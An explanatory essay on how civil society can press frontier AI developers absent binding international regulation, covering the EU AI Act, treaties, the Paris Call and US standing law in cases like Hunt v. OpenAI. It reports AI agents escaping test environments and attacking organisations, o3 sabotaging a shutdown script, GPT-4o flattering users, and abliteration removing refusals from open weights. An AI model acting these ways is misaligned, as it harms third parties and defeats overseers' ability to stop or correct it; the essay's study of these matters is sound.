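# How civil society can influence frontier language models without binding international regulation

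## Who controls frontier language models, and which rules bind them

A frontier language model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, built around processing and producing language. A few companies make these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China, and people use them almost everywhere. No binding transnational regime covers this activity, meaning rules that legally oblige developers or states across many countries and that some body can enforce. There is a regional law in the European Union, a treaty that has not taken effect, and many declarations and promises. Part of the pressure for more caution comes from civil society, which here means individuals, academics and non-governmental organisations outside government and the companies, together with employees who speak out publicly.

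### Who decides

The company that develops a model decides whether to train it, when to release it, what users may do with it and when to withdraw it. Investors, chip suppliers, cloud providers and large customers can press the company on these decisions because it needs their money or hardware. Most other people have no such leverage. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), a study for the American research institute RAND, starts from the concentration of frontier work in private firms and adds that technical progress is outpacing policy and regulation.

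Governments can also pressure a company without legislating. In early 2026 the US government required Anthropic to allow every lawful defence use of its models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government then cut ties with the company's products and designated it a national security risk. *The AI Governance Void* (2026), an essay from the civil society group GPD, attributes the dispute to missing law. The United States had no comprehensive federal statute on the use of AI, so no public rule settled whether the company's internal policy or its customer's demand should prevail. People outside the company and the government had no say in the dispute, whichever side was right.

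### Hosted models and open weights

How much control a company keeps over a model after release depends on how it releases it. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. A company that hosts a model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send text to those servers and receive replies. People mostly use Claude and OpenAI's GPT models this way. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open weights as trained weights that the developer releases for anyone to download and run. Open source is a stricter term, which also requires the training data and code. Mozilla's survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases met the usual definition's requirement for information about the data.

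A company can respond to complaints about a model more fully when it hosts the model than when it has published the weights. It can retrain a hosted model, add filters, close accounts or take the model offline, and every user gets the change at once. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users complained that it flattered them and agreed with whatever they said. If OpenAI had published the weights of that version, it could have offered a corrected one, but it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. People who download a model can also alter it, for example through abliteration, which edits the weights so that the model stops refusing harmful requests.

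The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's September survey put the usual lag at about four months, both on a general index of capabilities and on the length of task a model can complete. The lag is longer in hacking and other cyber skills, where Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found the top open-weight model six to seven months behind closed models.

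On current trends, a civil society campaign that persuades a company to block a dangerous ability in its hosted model may gain only three to seven months before a downloadable model with similar ability appears, quite possibly from a developer in another country whom the campaign never reached. The estimate is rough, since test scores are an imperfect guide to what a model can do in the wrong hands, but this short delay is why some people want the law to restrict open weights altogether. Others point to the benefits of open release, such as independent research and speech models for languages with no commercial market. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

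### What can go wrong

Concerns about frontier language models fall into four groups, which differ in who is harmed and how easily an outsider can prove the harm.

Misuse is the use of a working model for a harmful purpose. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, whom it judged to be working for the Chinese state, had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Anthropic held the logs, and the public knows about the case because the company chose to publish it.

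Harm to users can come from ordinary conversation. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son. Such cases have a specific victim and a written record, which the other three groups of risks often lack.

Agents acting outside their limits are a newer concern. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the agents had broken out of testing environments in both cases. A model can therefore harm third parties before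 any customer has used it, and a rule that applies only from release comes too late to prevent that.

Loss of control would mean that people could no longer correct or stop a system. The summer's breaches are better read as a warning of this than as an example of it. Most of the direct evidence comes from staged tests. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. Nobody can say with confidence how such behaviour carries over to stronger models in real use. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, said in a statement carried by Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic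 harm, on its own or through malicious users.

### The instruments that exist

The table shows the status in early December 2026 of five instruments, or families of instruments, that come up when people ask who controls frontier language models.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Can a private person invoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies that place models on the EU market | European Commission, through its AI Office | Not these rules; anyone may complain about certain AI systems |
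| Council of Europe AI convention | States that ratify it; not yet in force | No body with power to fine companies | No |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Nobody | Nobody | No; outsiders can take part in the Dialogue |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nobody in law; signatories made promises | Nobody | No |
| Company commitments | Nobody in law, as a rule | The company itself | Not directly |

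The AI Act is the only entry in this table that binds companies now and has an enforcer. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales.

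The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* lets any individual or organisation complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. These are chiefly systems whose maker also built the underlying model, according to guidance from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The tool excludes complaints about the duties of model providers. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers those duties, but it is open only to companies that have built a product on someone else's model. A charity that suspects a developer of inadequate risk assessment can write to the AI Office, but it cannot lodge a formal complaint under the provisions that matter most to it.

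The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drew up the only binding international treaty on AI. It is open to states outside Europe, and the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel have signed it, but China has not. A state must ratify the treaty to be bound by its obligations. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member. It takes effect more than three months after that threshold is met, so even if enough states had ratified it in the autumn, it could not have been in force by December.

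Entry into force would change less for companies than the term "binding treaty" suggests, because the convention places its obligations on states and gives them some choice in how they apply it to private firms. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on the AI Act, which is already law.

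The United Nations offers evidence and a meeting place. Its scientific panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 that covered topics from the state of the science to child safety and human rights. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the panel could give governments a shared body of evidence if it keeps its independence and political legitimacy. A few days after the report, the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought more than 4,200 participants, including companies, academics and civil society, from nearly 170 states to Geneva. It meets again in New York in May 2027. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, notes that the Dialogue does not replace the work of smaller forums such as the G7 and the OECD. It also finds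 no common ground on human rights in the national statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked human rights, while the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention them.

The Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November 2026, involved the companies more directly, since several of them signed it. The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society endorsers, and says others may still join. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft appear on both lists. Stanciuc (2026) reported in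 *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration, which sets no shared limits on risk, is too weak.

How a company releases a model limits what it can promise about it. In the Paris Call, developers undertook to install mechanisms to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. This promise covers the setting in which the summer's breaches happened, so it improves on rules that cover only released products. However, it cannot cover downloaded copies. On open weights, the developers only acknowledged the risk that someone removes the safeguards and the importance of addressing it.

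Companies' voluntary commitments are older and looser. These are public promises about safety that no law required. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google and Meta, promised to publish safety frameworks, to name the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below that level. Each company sets the level itself and judges whether its own models exceed it.

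### Why a regional law is not a worldwide regime

The AI Act's model rules apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, according to European Commission guidance. A developer in California or Beijing that wants European customers must comply, and may find it cheaper to follow one procedure everywhere than to keep a separate one for Europe. People outside the EU may then gain some protection from a law they had no part in making.

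They have no right to that protection. A company can keep a model off the European market, or give European users a more restricted version than everyone else gets. A European fine punishes a breach of European duties. It does not compensate a user in Nairobi or give Kenya's government the power to inspect. The same territorial link makes it unclear whether the law covers what happens inside a laboratory. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's breaches. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this request the first enforcement test of the rules. By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations. But the Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during tests. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree on whether the Act applies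 at all. People familiar with the Commission's thinking, however, told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment.

Comparable law does not seem close in the United States either, where most of the leading companies are based. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, another RAND study, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) report that the federal government is perceived as unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures against catastrophic AI risk in the next five to ten years. They advise decision-makers to concentrate on what can be done without such measures.

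### Four ways to influence a company

Cibralic and colleagues asked what business and civil society could do in the meantime. They drew on published literature, interviews with practitioners and five tabletop exercises, in which participants play through an imagined crisis. They grouped the possible actions into three roles. Developers, cloud providers and firms that deploy AI can manage technical risks, for instance by keeping a separate risk function and documenting the case that a system is safe. Purchasers, investors and insurers can make safety a condition of doing business. Employers, unions, philanthropies and community organisations can help people through the disruption by providing retraining and credible information.

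This division of labour is sensible among people who are willing to act, but it is less useful to someone facing an unwilling company. The first role falls mostly to the companies themselves, and the second to organisations with a great deal of money to spend or withhold. The third helps society cope with AI but does not necessarily change any model. *Beyond Regulation*, a short commentary on what appears to be the same study, objects that the study relies too heavily on voluntary corporate governance. The study's method also limits its findings, because interviews and exercises can show that an action is feasible but not that it has ever changed a company's decision.

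People can influence a company by working for it, building safety tools for it, testing its models, arguing with its staff, suing it, investing in it, selling it chips, insuring it or buying from a rival. Listing these relations helps to find overlooked options, but they give very unequal influence. A supplier of advanced chips can stop a training run, while a single subscriber who cancels will have almost no effect. A coarser division is more useful for civil society. It sorts the options into four main groups by what must happen between the outsider's act and the company's decision.

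Outsiders can give people with the power to act information they did not have. For example, a researcher who finds a flaw can tell the company, its customers or the press. This requires skill and some access to the model, but no legal right, and it fails when the recipients do not want to use the information.

Outsiders can damage a company's reputation, cause it to lose customers and staff, or force it to spend money on legal fees. The company can still accept these losses and carry on, and a well-funded one can do so for a long time.

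An outsider can also complain to a regulator or bring a claim in court. These authorities can use their existing powers to compel what the outsider could only request. However, the law may not let that outsider start the process, and a regulator may have discretion to do nothing.

Finally, outsiders can try to change the rules. A new law also binds a company's competitors, and it stays in place after public attention moves on. But changing the law is the slowest of the four, and the new law usually applies only within the jurisdiction that passed it.

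A single act often works in more than one of these four ways. An employee who publishes an internal document informs the public and may also give a regulator grounds for an inquiry. A lawsuit costs the company money to defend even if the court dismisses it. All four become much less effective once the model's weights are on thousands of other machines, because the company no longer controls the model.

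The evidence that any of them caused a given change varies a great deal. OpenAI's reversal over GPT-4o is among the clearest cases, because the complaints were public, the company acted within days, and it gave the flattery as its reason. It was also an easy concession, since few customers wanted the faulty version. The effect of the Paris Call is much harder to judge. Its developers agreed to support independent evaluation of their models "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", and a company that already admitted outside evaluators could sign that without changing anything.

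## Why concerned citizens and groups usually cannot sue

In the United States, most people who ask a court to make a company change a frontier language model or take it off the market fail before any judge considers whether the model is dangerous. They lack standing, the legal right of a particular person or group to bring a particular claim. They are seeking an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. This looks like the most direct option to people worried about these models because the company would have to obey the order, and it needs neither a new law nor a willing regulator.

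Federal courts derive the standing requirement from Article III of the US Constitution, which lets them decide only "cases" and "controversies". The US Supreme Court restated the test in *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a dispute about an abortion drug. The plaintiff (the person who sues) must show an injury in fact, meaning a concrete and personal harm that has already happened or is imminent. The plaintiff must also show causation, meaning that the defendant's conduct probably caused or will cause the injury, and redressability, meaning that the order the plaintiff wants is likely to remedy it. If the plaintiff fails to show even one of these, the court has no power to hear the case.

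State courts have their own rules on standing. In November 2026, four nonprofits filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against five AI developers in a California state court.

### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a policy lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in federal court there in May 2025. He represented himself and asked for an injunction barring OpenAI's products from the state until the company could demonstrate comprehensive safety measures.

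*Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt's opinion article for Scientific American, describes how he first spent two years working with state legislators on bills that would, among other things, have created an Office of AI Safety. The bills died soon after they were introduced. OpenAI had itself endorsed several of the measures he then sought in court, such as devoting 20 per cent of its resources to safety research. But outsiders normally have no right to enforce a voluntary commitment, so Hunt relied on Hawaii's general law on defective products, negligence and public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with rights that the public holds in common). A federal court could hear these state-law claims because he and OpenAI came from different states, but to sue there he had to meet the federal test of standing.

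In September 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the suit, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). In deciding whether to dismiss, the judge took Hunt's allegations as true and noted that OpenAI did not appear to dispute that AI carries certain risks. The court therefore did not find that the products were safe.

Hunt's first difficulty was that the complaint described harms that might never happen. The judge italicised its verbs: professional jobs "could face" disruption, AI systems "may misappropriate" Hawaiian cultural knowledge, the language "could face new challenges". A plaintiff who wants an injunction must show a future injury that is "certainly impending", a phrase from Clapper v. Amnesty International USA (2013). In that case, the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and rights groups could not sue over their fear that the US government would intercept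 their calls with people abroad. The judge found that Hunt's alleged harms depended on a long chain of possibilities, and that the economic and social ones were also too general to be concrete.

In July 2026 a federal court in California ruled on Thele v. Google, in which users objected that Google had switched on its Gemini assistant in their email and chat by default. Wen, a lawyer whose firm defends companies in class actions, reports that the users failed because they described what Gemini "could have" read but named nothing that it had read. They could not get an injunction either, because they could remove any future risk by switching the feature off. Past harm is not always enough to get an injunction. In City of Los Angeles v. Lyons (1983), the Supreme Court let a man whom police had choked sue for compensation, but not for an order against chokeholds, because he could not show that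 the police were likely to choke him again. Someone already hurt by a chatbot may face the same objection when asking a federal court to order changes to it.

The injury must also be personal. Hunt described risks to the economy, culture and welfare of Hawaii without explaining how they would affect him differently from any other resident. The Supreme Court has not always applied this requirement so strictly. In Federal Election Commission v. Akins (1998), it accepted that a concrete harm can be an injury in fact even if a great many people suffer it, as when one product injures thousands. But Hunt described possible losses to the state, not to himself, so he would probably have failed on the less strict reading too.

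The plaintiff argued that his specialised knowledge of AI risk and record of advocacy gave him a personal stake, because Hawaii's Supreme Court treats such people as having one. The federal judge replied that plaintiffs in federal court must meet the stricter federal standard, and cited a 1988 appeal in which another plaintiff had relied on "computer expertise" and lost. This is probably the most important part of the ruling for academics. Unless the flaw harms them, researchers who discover a dangerous flaw in a model have no more right to sue over it than someone who reads about it in the newspaper.

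Hunt's case failed on redressability because other companies with comparable systems could have kept operating in Hawaii, and the judge did not see how removing OpenAI alone would cure the problems Hunt described. Hunt replied that OpenAI dominated the market. He cited Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal environmental agency's failure to regulate greenhouse gases, although it was unclear how much American rules would slow global warming. The judge distinguished that case because Congress had authorised such challenges by statute, so the plaintiff faced a lighter test, whereas no such statute covered Hunt's claim.

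The more companies sell similar models, the harder it is to show that stopping any one of them would help. A risk that the whole industry creates is therefore harder to bring to court than a risk that one firm creates. A plaintiff could partly overcome this problem by suing all the main developers together, but the problem would remain for open weights already in circulation.

OpenAI also disputed causation, but the judge did not rule on it separately. Hunt would have had difficulty showing it. If an accounting firm in Honolulu dismisses half its staff, the reason may be OpenAI's model, a rival's model or a bad year, and in every case the firm's managers made the decision.

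The judge gave Hunt until 8 October 2025 to rewrite four of his five claims. Rewriting could not save the fifth, which relied on a doctrine that obliges Hawaii's government, but not private companies, to protect natural resources for the public. Hunt filed an amended complaint with a new request for an immediate order, and on 9 October the judge told OpenAI to respond, according to *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025), from the legal news service Mealey's. *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025), also from Mealey's, reports that OpenAI repeated the two arguments that had succeeded earlier, that the harms were potential and that shutting OpenAI out of Hawaii would not redress them. No ruling on the amended complaint has been reported.

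### Cousart and the town hall

The Hawaii judge also quoted Cousart v. OpenAI, an earlier case that failed for reasons other than standing, though people sometimes cite it as a defeat on standing. ChatGPT users had brought a class action against OpenAI and Microsoft in California in 2023 over the use of personal data to train AI models. Legal Newsline's *Defendant* quotes an early version of the complaint, 117 pages long with 230 footnotes, which also accused the companies of disregarding a "potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". OpenAI replied that the plaintiffs had not identified any specific information of their own that it had taken.

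By May 2024 the complaint had grown to 204 pages, and Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed it in a two-page ruling. Brittain (2024) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now* that the judge found the complaint's length and irrelevant material made it nearly impossible to assess the legal claims. More than three pages discussed copyright, although the plaintiffs had made no copyright claim. Chhabria wrote that AI might well raise grave concerns for society, but that the plaintiffs had come to "a court of law, not a town hall meeting". The plaintiffs were allowed to file a shorter complaint but decided not to, according to *Plaintiffs Won't Amend Privacy Action Involving ChatGPT After Dismissal*, also from Mealey's.

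Unlike Hunt, these plaintiffs had at least the beginnings of a personal grievance, since they said the companies had used the plaintiffs' data. Their general case against AI may have mattered most to them, but it was of no use to the judge and made the personal claim harder to find.

### A small chance of a very large loss

Catastrophic risk fits the injury test particularly badly. Suppose a developer is about to release a model in a state with one million residents, and everyone agrees that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will use it to cause a disaster there that kills 10,000 people.

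The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the loss, which is 0.001 × 10,000, or 10 deaths a year. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the expected cost is $100 million a year. A safeguard that halves the probability would save $50 million a year on average, so it is worth having if it costs the developer $20 million a year.

Suppose a resident asks a federal court to order the safeguard. The chance of the disaster is 0.1 per cent in any one year and about 1 per cent over ten years, so nobody could call it "certainly impending". The Supreme Court has sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead, but that hardly helps the resident, whose own chance of dying is 1 in 100,000 a year (a 1 in 1,000 chance of the disaster multiplied by a 1 in 100 chance of dying in it). At $10 million a death, that is an expected loss of $100 a year.

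A second neighbour can prove that the same release will disable a device in her house that will cost $100 to replace. Her injury is small, but it is certain, concrete and her own, so it counts as an injury in fact. The first neighbour faces the same expected loss but has no injury in fact. Even the second neighbour could not use her standing over the device to sue over the risk of disaster, because a plaintiff needs standing for each claim and each remedy.

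The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI in New York over the use of their articles in training. The judge refused an injunction because they had not shown a "substantial risk" that ChatGPT would reproduce their articles word for word, as JURIST reported in *US judge dismisses media outlets' copyright suit against OpenAI* (2024). The training data came from so many sources that ChatGPT was unlikely to reproduce any particular article. That may be true of each publisher's articles even if the model is almost certain to reproduce some publisher's article eventually.

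The publishers or the residents might try to add their risks together, as an appeals court in Washington once allowed. In 2006 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged a federal rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The extra lifetime risk of skin cancer was around 1 in 200,000 for each person, but the group had nearly half a million members, so the court inferred that two to four of them would develop the disease. The Supreme Court left little room for this approach in Summers v. Earth Island Institute (2009), when it refused to rely on the statistical likelihood that some unnamed member of a group would be harmed.

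The invented case would fail even under the more generous approach. People get skin cancer more or less independently, so a large enough group is almost sure to include a victim. In the invented case, a disaster kills either 10,000 people or nobody, so even if all one million residents joined the suit, there would still be a 99.9 per cent chance that none of them came to harm that year.

### Groups that spend money on the problem

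Non-governmental organisations used to have an argument that individuals lacked, known as diversion of resources. A group would argue that the defendant's conduct had injured it by forcing it to spend staff time and money countering that conduct. An organisation that tests chatbots or warns parents about them would find this argument easy to make.

The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines in the U.S., relaxed its conditions for the abortion drug mifepristone in 2016 and 2021. Four medical associations that opposed abortion sued, together with several doctors, none of whom prescribed the drug. The associations argued that the agency had caused them to conduct their own studies, draft petitions and educate the public, which took resources away from their other priorities. In Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument, holding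 that a group without a concrete injury of its own "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying for research and advocacy against the defendant. Otherwise, any group could create a right to sue over anything by starting a campaign about it.

The associations had relied on Havens Realty v. Coleman (1982). In that case, a property company had falsely told a Black tester that it had no vacancies, and a fair-housing group said the company's discrimination had impaired the group's counselling of people looking for homes. The Court now called Havens an unusual case and declined to extend it. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, welcomed the decision as the cutback of diversion-of-resources standing that one of its writers had called for.

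Groups may still have standing in some cases. If a chatbot kept giving out a wrong number for a suicide helpline, the charity that runs the helpline could argue that the developer was interfering with a service it already provided. That injury is much closer to the one in Havens than money spent on a campaign is. A group can also sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them would have standing to sue individually, though Justice Clarence Thomas questioned this rule in a separate opinion in the 2024 case.

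Groups that sue a government agency for regulating someone else too loosely must also show that this laxity injures them through the choices of other people. The doctors in the mifepristone case predicted that looser rules would send more patients to their emergency rooms and take time away from others, but the Court found this too speculative. An AI safety group that sued a federal agency for failing to regulate OpenAI would have to trace its injury in the same way.

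### Should courts hear such cases?

OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hunt's case described his complaints as policy issues that a court could not resolve without "subjectively balancing competing society-wide policy interests", according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). OpenAI also argued that the Constitution leaves such questions to Congress and the president, but the judge did not need to decide that point.

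The argument is serious, even though a company has obvious reasons to make it. Hunt wanted to remove a widely used product from an entire state, and the many residents who wanted to keep it were not in the courtroom. A legislature can hear from them, compromise, spend money and revise its decision the next year, whereas a judge mostly has to choose between two parties on the evidence they bring. A plaintiff with a real injury also gives the judge definite facts to work with. A looser rule would also help people with aims other than more caution about AI. For example, it would have let the associations in the mifepristone case argue for restricting a drug that they neither prescribed nor took.

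The opposing argument is that standing works tolerably well for products that hurt people one at a time, because the earliest victims sue, which gives the manufacturer a reason to improve the product. A single very large disaster may have no early victims. People would have standing only afterwards, when an injunction is useless and compensation may be worth little. In the invented example, the damages would be $100 billion, more than many companies could pay. A company that expects to go bankrupt long before paying in full has less reason to buy the safeguard, even though the safeguard is worth more than it costs.

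The U.S. Supreme Court has considered the complaint that nobody may be able to sue, and does not regard it as a reason to find standing. It holds that some issues belong to the political and democratic processes, and that citizens who dislike what the law allows can go to the legislature or the executive. Hunt had gone to the legislature, and his bills had died. That alone is a weak argument for letting him sue, because he had access to the political process and lost. The argument is stronger if the harm is irreversible and lawmakers are likely to act only after it has happened.

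The rule is easier to defend for gradual harms, such as job losses and misinformation, than for a sudden and irreversible catastrophe. If gradual harms are serious, there will be identifiable people who have lost something and voters who are angry about it. Courts and elections can do little to correct a catastrophe in time. But the hardest part of hearing a case about catastrophic risk would be settling the probability. Everybody in the invented example agreed on 1 in 1,000, whereas experts disagree enormously about the real probabilities, and a judge would have to pick one.

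### Europe and the International Court of Justice

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, has been more willing to let a group speak for people who face a common danger. In Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland (April 2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained that their government was doing too little about climate change, which causes heatwaves that are especially dangerous to older women. Four members also complained in their own names. The Court declined to hear their individual complaints because they had not shown that climate change affected them intensely enough. It admitted the association's complaint and found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life.

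An association can bring such a case if it is lawfully established, exists to defend people against the threat in question, and can genuinely represent those it speaks for. It does not have to show that any member could bring the case alone. The Court reasoned that associations may be the only realistic way for ordinary people to defend themselves against such a complex problem, and that future generations, who will bear much of the burden, have no part in today's decisions. This reasoning is close to the argument that somebody must be able to sue, which the American justices had long rejected.

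An AI safety group could not simply copy the case, because the Court tied its looser rule for associations to the special features of climate change. The Court could also rely on decades of agreed climate science, while the United Nations' scientific panel on AI has only just begun its work. The Court hears complaints against states, not companies, so a group would have to argue that, say, France had failed to protect people from a known danger, and it would normally have to exhaust the French courts first. Winning does not guarantee a change of policy either. Two months after the Swiss judgment, Switzerland's parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

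The European Union's Court of Justice is stricter about who can sue. It generally requires private people who challenge an EU law to show that the law affects them individually. In Carvalho v. Parliament and Council (2021), it rejected a suit by families from several countries against the EU's climate targets, even though each family described its own losses. Its reasoning was similar to that of the judge in Honolulu.

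Citizens and charities cannot bring cases at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' principal court. Its statute allows only states to be parties, so an AI company cannot be sued there either, although certain UN bodies may ask the Court for advisory opinions. A government could sue another government for breaking international law, for instance by failing to prevent serious harm across a border, but only if both had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s and China has none, so either can be sued only under particular treaties that give the Court jurisdiction, or in cases it agrees to defend.

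States have one advantage over Hunt, which is that some treaties protecting a common interest, such as the convention against genocide, let any member state sue another without having been injured itself. No such treaty covers AI. The nearest precedent for a suit about a danger to everyone is discouraging. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had once tested nuclear weapons, filed cases against nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because only those three had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the Court dismissed all three because no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

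## Lawsuits that get past the standing barrier

Civil society groups can get past the federal standing test by suing in a state court with a looser test, supporting someone whom a model has already injured, or using a statute that gives citizens a right to sue. Nonprofits have tried the first two approaches against AI developers. The best-known citizen-suit statutes protect the environment, and plaintiffs have used them against AI companies over the power plants at their data centres.

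### A suit to freeze frontier development

Four nonprofits filed Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026, seeking far more than Hunt did. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund; Public Citizen, a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; and the Alliance for Secure AI. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

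The nonprofits call five business practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). These are recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones; developing AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual tasks; deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks; deploying systems that hack other people's computers; and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

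According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the plaintiffs want a court order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one it had on the day of filing. The order would also bar the companies from letting AI systems carry out or direct research into more capable systems by themselves.

The complaint opens with the July breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI did not discover until days later. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs then allege that agents tried to hack a university library in New Mexico, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

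They also quote the companies' leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. Two days before the suit, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. Such statements make it harder for the companies to dismiss the danger as imaginary. They are weaker evidence about any particular model, and a company that is selling shares has legal reasons to mention every bad outcome it can foresee.

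### Standing through lost money

The nonprofits are relying on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is unlawful under the UCL if it breaks some other law, and it can be unfair even if no other law forbids it. A private plaintiff who wins can get an injunction or the return of money, but not damages. Only public prosecutors can collect civil penalties.

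Until 2004, anybody could bring a UCL case on behalf of the general public without being harmed themselves. Some lawyers and businesses complained that this encouraged frivolous suits against small firms, and California's voters approved Proposition 64, which narrowed the law. A private plaintiff must now show both an injury in fact and a loss of money or property that the unfair competition caused, according to Public.Law's text of *Business and Professions Code section 17204*.

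This test is stricter than the federal one in that only economic losses count and an association cannot rely on its members' losses. It is otherwise much looser, because the loss can be very small, as long as it is real and the plaintiff's own, and Proposition 64 does not include the federal redressability requirement, which Hunt had failed to meet.

An individual can meet the test by showing that a company's deception led them to buy something. The California Supreme Court let people sue over locks they had bought because of an allegedly false "Made in U.S.A." label, even though there was nothing wrong with the locks. A subscriber who paid for a chatbot because of a false claim about its safety could make the same argument. But the most likely result would be an order to stop making the claim, which would leave the model unchanged.

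Nonprofits seldom lose money by buying a developer's product, so they need to show a different kind of loss to sue. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, claimed lost staff time when it sued the health insurer Aetna in 2012. Aetna had threatened to end its contracts with doctors who referred patients outside its network. The policy didn't apply to the association itself, but the association estimated that its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, writing a three-page guide for doctors, dealing with Aetna on their behalf and asking two state agencies to act.

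Two lower courts ruled that this was not enough. The appeals court reasoned that the association existed to help doctors, so it had lost nothing by helping them. Justice Evans (2023) disagreed, writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Cal. Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health of Cal., Inc*. Staff time is worth money to an organisation even if it pays fixed salaries, because the staff could have been doing something else. The court required that the group have a genuine mission that predates the dispute, that the practice threaten that mission, and that the group have spent the time or money on something other than the lawsuit.

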